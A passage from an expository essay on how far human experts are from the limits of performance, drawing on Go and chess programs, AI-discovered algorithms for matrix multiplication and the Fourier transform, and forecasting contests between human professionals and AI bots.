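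Adding Morse's stone to the two that Shin used puts the best human player up to three stones from perfect play, and other professionals perhaps four or five. The old guess of three was better than one might expect after AlphaGo's victories. It was probably a little low, because it referred to players who had never trained with a strong program. In 2017 DeepMind said its newest AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, although games between programs can exaggerate such gaps.

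Go experts were more wrong about what a three-stone gap would mean in an even game and which of their own habits were mistakes. For generations, teachers told students not to invade a corner early at the point three lines from each edge, because this would give the opponent too much influence over the centre. AlphaGo often played this move in 2017, and professionals now play it routinely.

According to Morse, Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did during their match, but KataGo was stronger at judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's impression, but if it is right, the best human Go player had the most room to improve in judgement. Narayanan, by contrast, attributes human weakness at chess to limits on computation, and Smith suspects that people are near the maximum in judgement.

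### What players learned from programs

Professional Go players improved once the programs were available. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for more than six decades, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became better.

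During those flat decades, professionals were at a local optimum, which they left within a few years of seeing stronger play. In 2015, their plateau would have looked like good evidence that they had reached the limit. A long plateau in a craft or in teaching could also be a local optimum, although those fields have no stronger player to learn from.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after a strong Go program became public. After the release, players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and they improved most in the early part of the game. Younger players gained more than older ones. Openings are the easiest part to copy because the same positions recur often, so some of the improvement may be memory rather than better judgement. In the second game of his match, Shin chose a long and complicated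 opening sequence whose correct moves he had learned from KataGo.

Programs can also teach people ideas to apply on their own. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters examples of them. All four then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before in new positions that used the same ideas. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle.

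### Chess

The best human chess player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated about 2,840. The program Stockfish is rated around 3,650 on CCRL, a list based on games between programs. The two scales may not match exactly, because top programs almost never play people in ordinary games. If the scales do match, the gap is about 800 points, and Carlsen could expect two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games against Stockfish.

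The best chess programs may be close to perfect play, at least when they play each other from the normal starting position. In a 2020 study by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, AlphaZero drew 88% of its games against itself with one second per move and 98% with one minute. Tournament organisers now start games between programs from positions that favour one side, because nearly all the games would otherwise be draws. Most experts think perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as it does in checkers, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a superintelligence could do little better than draw against Stockfish.

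Handicap games measure how much material the same skill can replace against people. The most extensive experiments use special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, which start the game without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, report these results:

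| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | a few minutes (blitz) | Hikaru Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
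| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | lost 20–14 |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. A rook is conventionally worth five pawns, and a grandmaster who loses a rook for nothing against another grandmaster normally resigns.

More thinking time helps people a great deal. With a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 when its opponents had 90 minutes, even though Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these experiments, estimates that at the longer time limit a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela playing without a rook, and a player rated about 2,600 against Leela playing without a knight. The second estimate fits a January 2025 match in which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had an extra knight and long time limits. Blass (2025), in *GM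 Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin was leading 4–3 before the final game.

Even small amounts of thinking time matter. When Leela gave up its queen for a knight, international masters and grandmasters did so badly at three minutes per game that Kaufman allowed them one extra second per move. Leela then performed more than 100 points worse, although its opponents had also had more practice by that point. After more than 400 games, Xiong was the only opponent with a winning record.

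Leela without a queen scores roughly evenly in blitz against players rated about 2,400, just below international master level. If long games lowered its performance by 600 points, as they did when it played without a rook, a good club player rated about 1,800 could score evenly against it.

Every move Leela could make in these games would probably lose against a perfect opponent. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess programs, explains that creating and keeping tension matters much more than finding the objectively best move, even if it means sacrificing another pawn or two. In the Jerusalem games, players with an extra rook won only when Stockfish graded their moves at 97% accuracy or better, and some lost with accuracy above 90%.

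Several years earlier, the program Komodo had played a similar event with a handicap of only a knight. Much of the progress since then has come from training programs for handicap games and changing how they search, rather than from getting closer to perfect play. The results show how much a very skilled player can gain from its opponents' mistakes, but it gains less when people have time to avoid them.

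### Computing power and playing strength

In a 2018 article for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue for diminishing returns. Over more than thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the best program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. Felten was mainly arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, since designing better machines might show the same pattern.

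Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. Gaining 500 points then takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original computing power, and gaining 1,000 points takes about a million times the original.

However, when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Each 400-point gain multiplies those odds by ten, if we ignore draws. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, but someone who cares about beating a particular opponent might prefer the odds.

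A further reply is that programs passed the human range quickly despite these diminishing returns. In chess, a program first reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 14 years later. By 2009, a program running on a mobile phone had won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Ke Jie 19 months later. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and within a day and a half of training overtook the version that had beaten Lee.

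The two arguments are compatible, because Felten's is about how much each further gain requires and the reply is about where people are on the scale. Diminishing returns would keep machines near the human level only if the returns fell sharply at about that level, which did not happen in these games. The chess data also cannot show how much a more intelligent system would gain with the same computer, because computing power is not the same as intelligence.

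### What games leave out

Games may understate what intelligence can do elsewhere, because their fixed rules allow new strategies but no new tools or materials. Glassmakers, for example, changed their whole method when they began floating glass on molten tin.

In chess, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so they have all the information needed for a perfect move, however hard that move is to work out. Doctors and forecasters rarely have all the information they need, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception.

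Practice in games is also unusually quick. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and each one ended with a clear result. Go programs win mostly by gaining a fraction of a point on many moves, and it took millions of games to learn which moves. The AI tutor trial in Sierra Leone took eight weeks to test a single way of teaching. A system that had to learn to teach from real pupils would get far fewer attempts and might have to wait months for each result.

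## Algorithms once thought close to the best possible

An algorithm is a procedure that solves a problem in fixed steps, such as long multiplication on paper. Basic algorithms are very mature, since people have multiplied numbers for thousands of years and programmers have had strong reasons to save steps since the first computers. Nobody can prove how far the best Go players are from perfect play, but for some problems mathematicians can prove that every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain number of steps. In autumn 2026, AI systems found algorithms that are faster in theory for several basic tasks, and for two of them they also proved how much more improvement is possible.

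### Counting steps and proving limits

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. Doubling the input multiplies the work by four if the steps grow as *n*², and by eight if they grow as *n*³. The power of *n*, called the exponent, does not reflect constant factors, so a method that takes 2*n*² steps has the same exponent as one that takes a million times as many.

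A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps. Suppose someone has to put five weights in order using only a balance that compares two at a time. The weights could be in any of 120 orders. Each weighing has two outcomes, so six weighings can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. No method can therefore always succeed with six. A known method always succeeds with seven, so seven is the fewest weighings that any method can guarantee.

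For a million items, the same argument gives a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million, or 2.5% above the minimum. This minimum applies only to methods that compare items, and a computer can also sort whole numbers digit by digit, without comparing any two.

Without a lower bound, experts can only guess where the limit is. *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) reports that for millennia mathematicians believed no method was faster than the long multiplication taught in schools, which takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could have an exponent below 2. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, heard him say so at a seminar and found a faster method within a week.

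To multiply 47 by 32, the school method takes four products of single digits, while Karatsuba's method takes only three products: 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 2 = 14 and (4 + 7) × (3 + 2) = 55. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 29, the number of tens, so the answer is 1,200 + 290 + 14 = 1,504. This hardly helps with two-digit numbers, but the same trick works on the halves of a long number, then on the halves of those halves, and the savings multiply. For numbers with n digits, the work grows in proportion to about n^1.58 instead of n^2.

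### Matrix multiplication

Computer graphics and neural networks depend on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two square matrices, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, combines every row of the first with every column of the second. Each combination takes *n* multiplications and gives one of the answer's *n*² entries, so the method takes *n*³ multiplications in total.

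In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained to Quanta Magazine (2024) that a fast algorithm for small matrices also gives one for large matrices. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat each block like a single number, and use the same method again inside the blocks. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

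No method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Most experts expected someone to reach 2 eventually, IFLScience reported. They had no proof, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes opinions on the question to "a sense of how the world should be".

In the 1980s Strassen introduced a technique called the laser method, which gave an exponent of 2.479. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes how Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd then used a stronger version to reach 2.376. Every later improvement until August 2026 refined the same method. The last came from Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reformulated the method's core calculation and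 used machine learning techniques to increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, to refine the program that searches for the best parameter values. This lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, which would save about 0.15% of the steps for matrices with 10,000 rows.

Researchers already had evidence that the gains were shrinking because of the method, rather than because the true exponent was about 2.37. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the laser method could never get below 2.3078.

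OpenAI then published AI-generated proofs that started from a different problem, multiplying polynomials. The first, in late September 2026, brought the exponent below 2.258, and the second, on 2 October, brought it to 9/4, or 2.25. The new approach lowered the exponent by 0.12 within weeks, slightly more than the laser method had in four decades.

OpenAI's proof showed that such an algorithm exists without constructing it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit version. We can think of a polynomial as a list of numbers, and multiplying two polynomials is like multiplying long numbers without carrying. To multiply the same list *A* by many others, Pass first replaces *c* + 1 of those lists with *c* differences between neighbouring ones, each shifted by one place. Pass then multiplies each difference by *A* and adds the results, again with shifts. Nearly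 everything cancels, leaving the first and last products with a row of zeros between them, and the other products can be worked out from there.

The saving comes from putting part of one more product into the row of zeros. This gives *c* + 2 useful results for *c* multiplications, and each encoded list is only one entry longer than before. Repeating the trick in many variables, and using it to shrink the matrices in every dimension, gives any exponent above

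(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With *c* = 10, the formula gives about 2.367, which is below the best result of the laser method. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

Other mathematicians showed that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4, but that was again a limit on one method. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that covers every algorithm, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that any better algorithm could also be used to build certain networks for checking whether all the words in a list are different, and that these networks would be smaller than their proven minimum size.

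The following table shows the number of steps for two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Steps at n = 10,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 billion | ordinary method |
| 2.81 | about 170 billion | Strassen, 1969 |
| 2.371 | about 3 billion | best known in August 2026 |
| 2.25 | 1 billion | proved optimal in November 2026 |
| 2 | 0.1 billion | what many experts expected |

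Lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 gives a speedup of about *n*^0.12, which is a factor of about 3 at this size. The further factor of ten that an exponent of 2 would have brought is impossible, even for a superintelligence.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. Phones and MRI scanners use it. Calculating it directly from the definition takes about *n*² steps for *n* measurements. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about *n* log *n* steps, where log *n* is the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching 1. For about a million measurements (2²⁰), log *n* is 20, so the FFT takes about 21 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion, roughly 52,000 times fewer.

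For decades, nobody knew whether the logarithm in the FFT's *n* log *n* steps was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026), a post on an applied mathematician's blog, says the algorithm beats the FFT only "in some VERY theoretical sense". In November OpenAI proved that the lowest possible number of steps grows as *n*√(log *n*), apart from an extra factor of log *n* raised to an arbitrarily small power.

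The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this task. Each step multiplies two available numbers by constants and adds the results. At a million measurements, the ratio of *n* log *n* to *n*√(log *n*) is √20, or about 4.5. On this count, the best possible algorithm would take about 230,000 times fewer steps than direct calculation. The FFT came within a factor of 4.5 of that in 1965.

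In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about *n* log *n* steps are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1, which seemed to support the view that the FFT was close to optimal. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that the new proof has no such restriction. Morgenstern's theorem is still true, so any circuit that does much better than the FFT must use constants larger than 1. These can magnify rounding errors, which the theoretical model ignores because it assumes exact arithmetic. Morgenstern's limit may therefore still matter to engineers.

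### Multiplying whole numbers

Later multiplication methods improved on Karatsuba's. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026), by a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains how the fast Fourier transform (FFT) can be used to multiply very long numbers. A program splits each number into short pieces and transforms both lists of pieces. It then multiplies the transformed lists entry by entry, reverses the transform and carries the digits. The transforms account for most of the computation.

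Using this idea, Arnold Schönhage and Strassen reached *n* log *n* log log *n* steps in 1971. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed the log log *n* factor and reached *n* log *n*. Harvey recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that people widely believed *n* log *n* was optimal.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats it. The algorithm arranges the pieces of a number in a grid with many dimensions, each with a different prime length. It transforms the grid along all dimensions at once instead of one after another. According to Vitalik, many elementary steps then merge into large batches of a simpler transform, and the algorithm can compute a whole batch in slightly fewer steps than computing the transforms separately would take.

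The number of steps grows as *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For numbers with a billion billion binary digits, *n* log *n* is about 6 × 10¹⁹, and the new formula lowers that by far less than one step. Harvey and van der Hoeven had earlier removed a factor of log log *n*, which is about 6 at this size.

Harvey nevertheless calls the new improvement enormous. Any fixed power of log *n*, however small, exceeds log log *n* once the numbers are long enough, so in theory the 2026 result is a much bigger advance than the 2021 one. He also suggests calling the lowest possible power of log *n* the "exponent of integer multiplication". When he wrote, it could have been anywhere from 0 to just below 1, and there was still no known limit on further improvement, unlike for matrix multiplication.

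Experts wrongly thought they had reached the limit for whole numbers, and for matrices they expected far more improvement than was possible. So we can't correct expert opinion by always assuming that more improvement is possible than experts think, or always assuming less. In both cases the experts were guessing without a lower bound. Professional Go players also had no proof when they guessed how far they were from perfect play, though their guess was better.

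### Speed on real computers

None of these theoretical advances makes computers faster in practice. Pass calls his matrix algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for methods that are faster only on inputs too large to occur in reality. The exponent leaves out the algorithm's constant factors, which are enormous. Vitalik thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic.

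Suppose the new method took a million times *n*^2.25 steps and the ordinary one took *n*³. The new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, where *n*^0.75 exceeds a million. Storing one such matrix would take about 80,000 terabytes. The true constant may be far larger than a million.

Some algorithms invented by humans are also galactic. In their proof, Harvey and van der Hoeven apply their 2021 method only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) binary digits, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ordinary software for multiplying long numbers uses the school method for the shorter ones, Karatsuba's for longer ones, and FFT-based methods once the numbers have many thousands of digits. Each method has a lower exponent than the one before but a larger constant, so it is faster only above a certain length. Strassen's matrix method also saves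 time on some large matrices, although many programs don't use it.

Even a perfect implementation of the Fourier transform, with no extra constant factor, would reduce the work for a million measurements only four- or fivefold. Maier points out that real programs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, which the theoretical model doesn't count.

An exponent also doesn't show how much improvement is possible at any particular size. In 2024 Quanta Magazine noted that the minimum number of multiplications was unknown even for three-by-three matrices. The best known method took 23, and the best proof ruled out only methods with fewer than 19. OpenAI's November paper is more informative than most because it gives a minimum of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for every size from two upwards. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million. The ordinary method uses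 2,000 times as many, so no method can reduce the number by a larger factor. It is unknown how much of this reduction would make a real computer faster.

The clearest practical gain came from much more modest work that didn't change the exponent. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrices into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one important operation 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

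### How often AI search beats the best known result

AlphaEvolve's search resembles the way violin makers improved their instruments. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, changes a program. Another program scores the result, and the better versions become the starting points for the next round. The changes are more intelligent than a violin maker's copying errors, and the system can try thousands of them.

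Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve in 2025 on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Later that year, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reported results on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most of them, beat it in several and fell short of it in others.

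A match can mean that the known solution is already the best possible. Mathematicians had proved or strongly suspected this for some of the 67 problems, and on those even a perfect system could only have matched the known solution. But a match can also mean that people and the machine stopped at the same local optimum, so the rate of matching doesn't show how often humans had already found the best possible solution.

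An improvement also doesn't show how much further improvement is possible. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch another sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592, so the gain was less than 0.2%, while the best proof at the time ruled out only numbers above 868. Some of AlphaEvolve's records were soon broken. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source successor to AlphaEvolve matched or surpassed the earlier system's results on five of nine test problems.

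Georgiev and colleagues also compared language models of different ability, which gives some evidence on the marginal return to intelligence. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as a stronger one. But it cost 15 to 30 times less for the same amount of text, so it was the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions, so more attempts apparently could not make up for less intelligence there.

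How much a better model helps also depends on how the system uses it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, as one of the first systems of this kind to make progress on open problems. FunSearch changed only 10 to 20 lines of a program and did not benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and does benefit. Testing FunSearch alone would have suggested that extra intelligence doesn't help with this work.

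In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it found only sets much larger than the best known. When they told it that a certain smaller size was possible, but not how to reach it, it quickly found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size. Mistakenly believing that a method is optimal could similarly discourage people from looking for a better one.

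Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long. It is much less suited to problems that require a new idea. The results on matrix multiplication fit this description. In August 2026, AlphaEvolve's refinements to the search program lowered the laser method's exponent by less than 0.0001. Less than two months later, another approach lowered it by 0.12.

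## Forecasting and the limits of prediction

Even an ideal forecaster would sometimes be wrong, because the evidence available today often doesn't settle what will happen tomorrow. Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks leave little room to improve on trained humans, and they give political forecasting as one of their two main examples. No theorem shows how accurate forecasting can get, but we can measure how accurate the best people are and watch whether any machine gets far ahead of them.

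### Irreducible error

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²).

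Take a large number of events that each have a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% every time will average

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

and nobody with the same information can do better. A forecaster who says 60% every time will average 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Her average Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), would be about 0.22. Of that, 0.21 is irreducible error and 0.01 comes from her own mistake. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would average 0.25. The forecaster has therefore already made three-quarters of the possible improvement, and a superintelligence could lower the score by only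 another 0.01.

However, the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose new evidence splits these events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The irreducible error is then 0.0475 in the first group and 0.2475 in the second, or about 0.15 on average. The evidence has reduced the irreducible error by about 0.06, six times the improvement that perfect reasoning could have made without it.

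Good calibration is not enough to show that a forecaster is near the limit of prediction. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If 70% of a set of events happen, someone who gave every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but will do much worse than someone who has new evidence about which events will happen.

It is often unclear whether a better forecast comes from better reasoning or from more information. The evidence that distinguished the events might have been public all along, in a document that nobody else had time to read. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to the "inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", or randomness in the world. In the same essay, they contrast the risk of an asteroid strike with the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the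 Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course to hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, they argue, more observations probably won't resolve the uncertainty, because it mostly reflects how unpredictably the future will unfold.

Many political questions lie between these two. If a president has already decided to dismiss a minister next week, a close adviser could predict the dismissal far better than any outsider. The irreducible error is high for the public and low for the adviser, although both are predicting the same event.

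### Chaos

Some things are unpredictable even though they follow exact laws. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the state of everything in nature at one moment. He thought it could calculate the whole future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that many systems are chaotic, which means that a small uncertainty about their present state grows exponentially. Every instrument has limited precision, so even an ideal reasoner starts with some error, and in a chaotic system that error eventually grows large enough to make the prediction useless.

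If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, halving the initial error extends the forecast by only a day and a half. Measurements ten times as precise extend it by five days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by 15 days. Heninger and Johnson call these returns logarithmic. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to five days. They expected much less improvement for thunderstorms, because errors in small features grow faster.

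Detailed weather forecasts are currently useful for about ten days. After that, Heninger and Johnson write, the simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year. They add that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can magnify to everyday size surprisingly quickly. This uncertainty would limit even a superintelligence with perfect instruments.

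Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is fairly predictable. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. Even the averages can be unpredictable, though, if the system shifts between kinds of behaviour or if its typical behaviour changes chaotically over time.

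People can also control some chaotic systems without predicting them far ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system on a regular path. The controller predicts only as far as the next push, then measures again and corrects. In the early 1980s NASA used the same sensitivity to small pushes to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel. A superintelligence might likewise be able to steer towards a distant outcome it could not foresee, if it could measure and act often enough. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point about people, that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

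It is less clear whether chaos limits political forecasting. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but say that how much this affects the whole brain is an unsolved question. They think it likely that some important human behaviour is impossible to predict. That would limit how accurate political forecasts can be, but we can't infer from it how close people are to that limit.

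### Storms and lives

Weather forecasting is a mature practice that has kept improving. In 2015 Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated that global forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, gained as much in one step. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The earlier models were therefore still well short of the limit after seventy years of work on computer forecasts.

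In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams used data on about 4,000 American families to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data had almost 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that for material hardship, the most predictable outcome, the best model's squared error was only about 23% lower than that from guessing the average for everyone. The reduction was about 19% for grades and about 5% for most of the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the most complex ones.

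Complex methods had been expected to find patterns in so many variables, but they had only about 2,100 families to learn from, so a better method or a larger sample might have done better. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguish two kinds of error. One comes from learning imperfectly from limited data, and data on more families could reduce it. The other remains because the survey missed something. A better survey could record some of what was missed, such as help from a particular relative, but no survey could record events that happen after the last interview.

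Predictions about lives can improve when the data contain more of the relevant facts. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish government records of some six million people, including their jobs, incomes and hospital visits. They then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was correct about 78% of the time in a group where half had died, which the researchers reported was about 11% better than the methods they compared it with. Many of these deaths are caused by illnesses already in the hospital records, whereas little in a nine-year-old's file indicates whether a parent will lose a job six years later.

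Forecasters can learn more from past hurricanes than from past political events. Hurricanes all follow the same physics, and there are detailed records of thousands of them. Each election or war happens only once, and the people involved may change their behaviour in response to predictions.

### The prediction about political events

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They applied this prediction particularly to humans working in teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They did not say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

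People have once before underestimated how well political events can be predicted. In a book published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts' political and economic predictions were barely better than chance. He later found a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, who predicted such events much better. The experts' accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well the best human forecasters could do, let alone to the best forecasting possible.

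Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most direct test of the new prediction. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The bots qualify on separate questions, so Metaculus can't choose the ones that happened to do well against the Pros. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it and see one another's forecasts, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half and see none of the Pros' work. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

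For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of 0 means the bots and the Pros were equally accurate. If the bots gave 60% to what happened and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots would score about −9.5. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists all six comparisons so far. The third column of the table converts each score into the probability the bots typically gave to what happened, as a share of the Pros' probability.

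| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to Pros' | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | no |

The Pros were ahead every time, but by summer 2026 their lead was far too small to distinguish from luck. The scores do not form a smooth trend, since the bots did worse in each of the first two quarters of 2025 than in 2024. The questions change every season, and there are few of them. In spring 2026 the teams had 99 questions in common, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true difference could have been a few points in either direction.

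The Pros still did better individually in summer 2026, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

This test fits the prediction unusually well, because the Pros are trained humans working as a team. But only some of the questions are about politics; others are about things like petrol prices or car deliveries. The Pros may also have better tools than Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis.

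In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI then won the Cup for the first time. Metaculus forecasters had given an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. One win doesn't show that bots are generally better than humans, because the Cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. Preseen's bot, which came third in the spring, had fallen to 40th partway through the summer.

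Ordinary AI models without special forecasting software do less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring, but many entrants had answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd.

### Parity on ForecastBench

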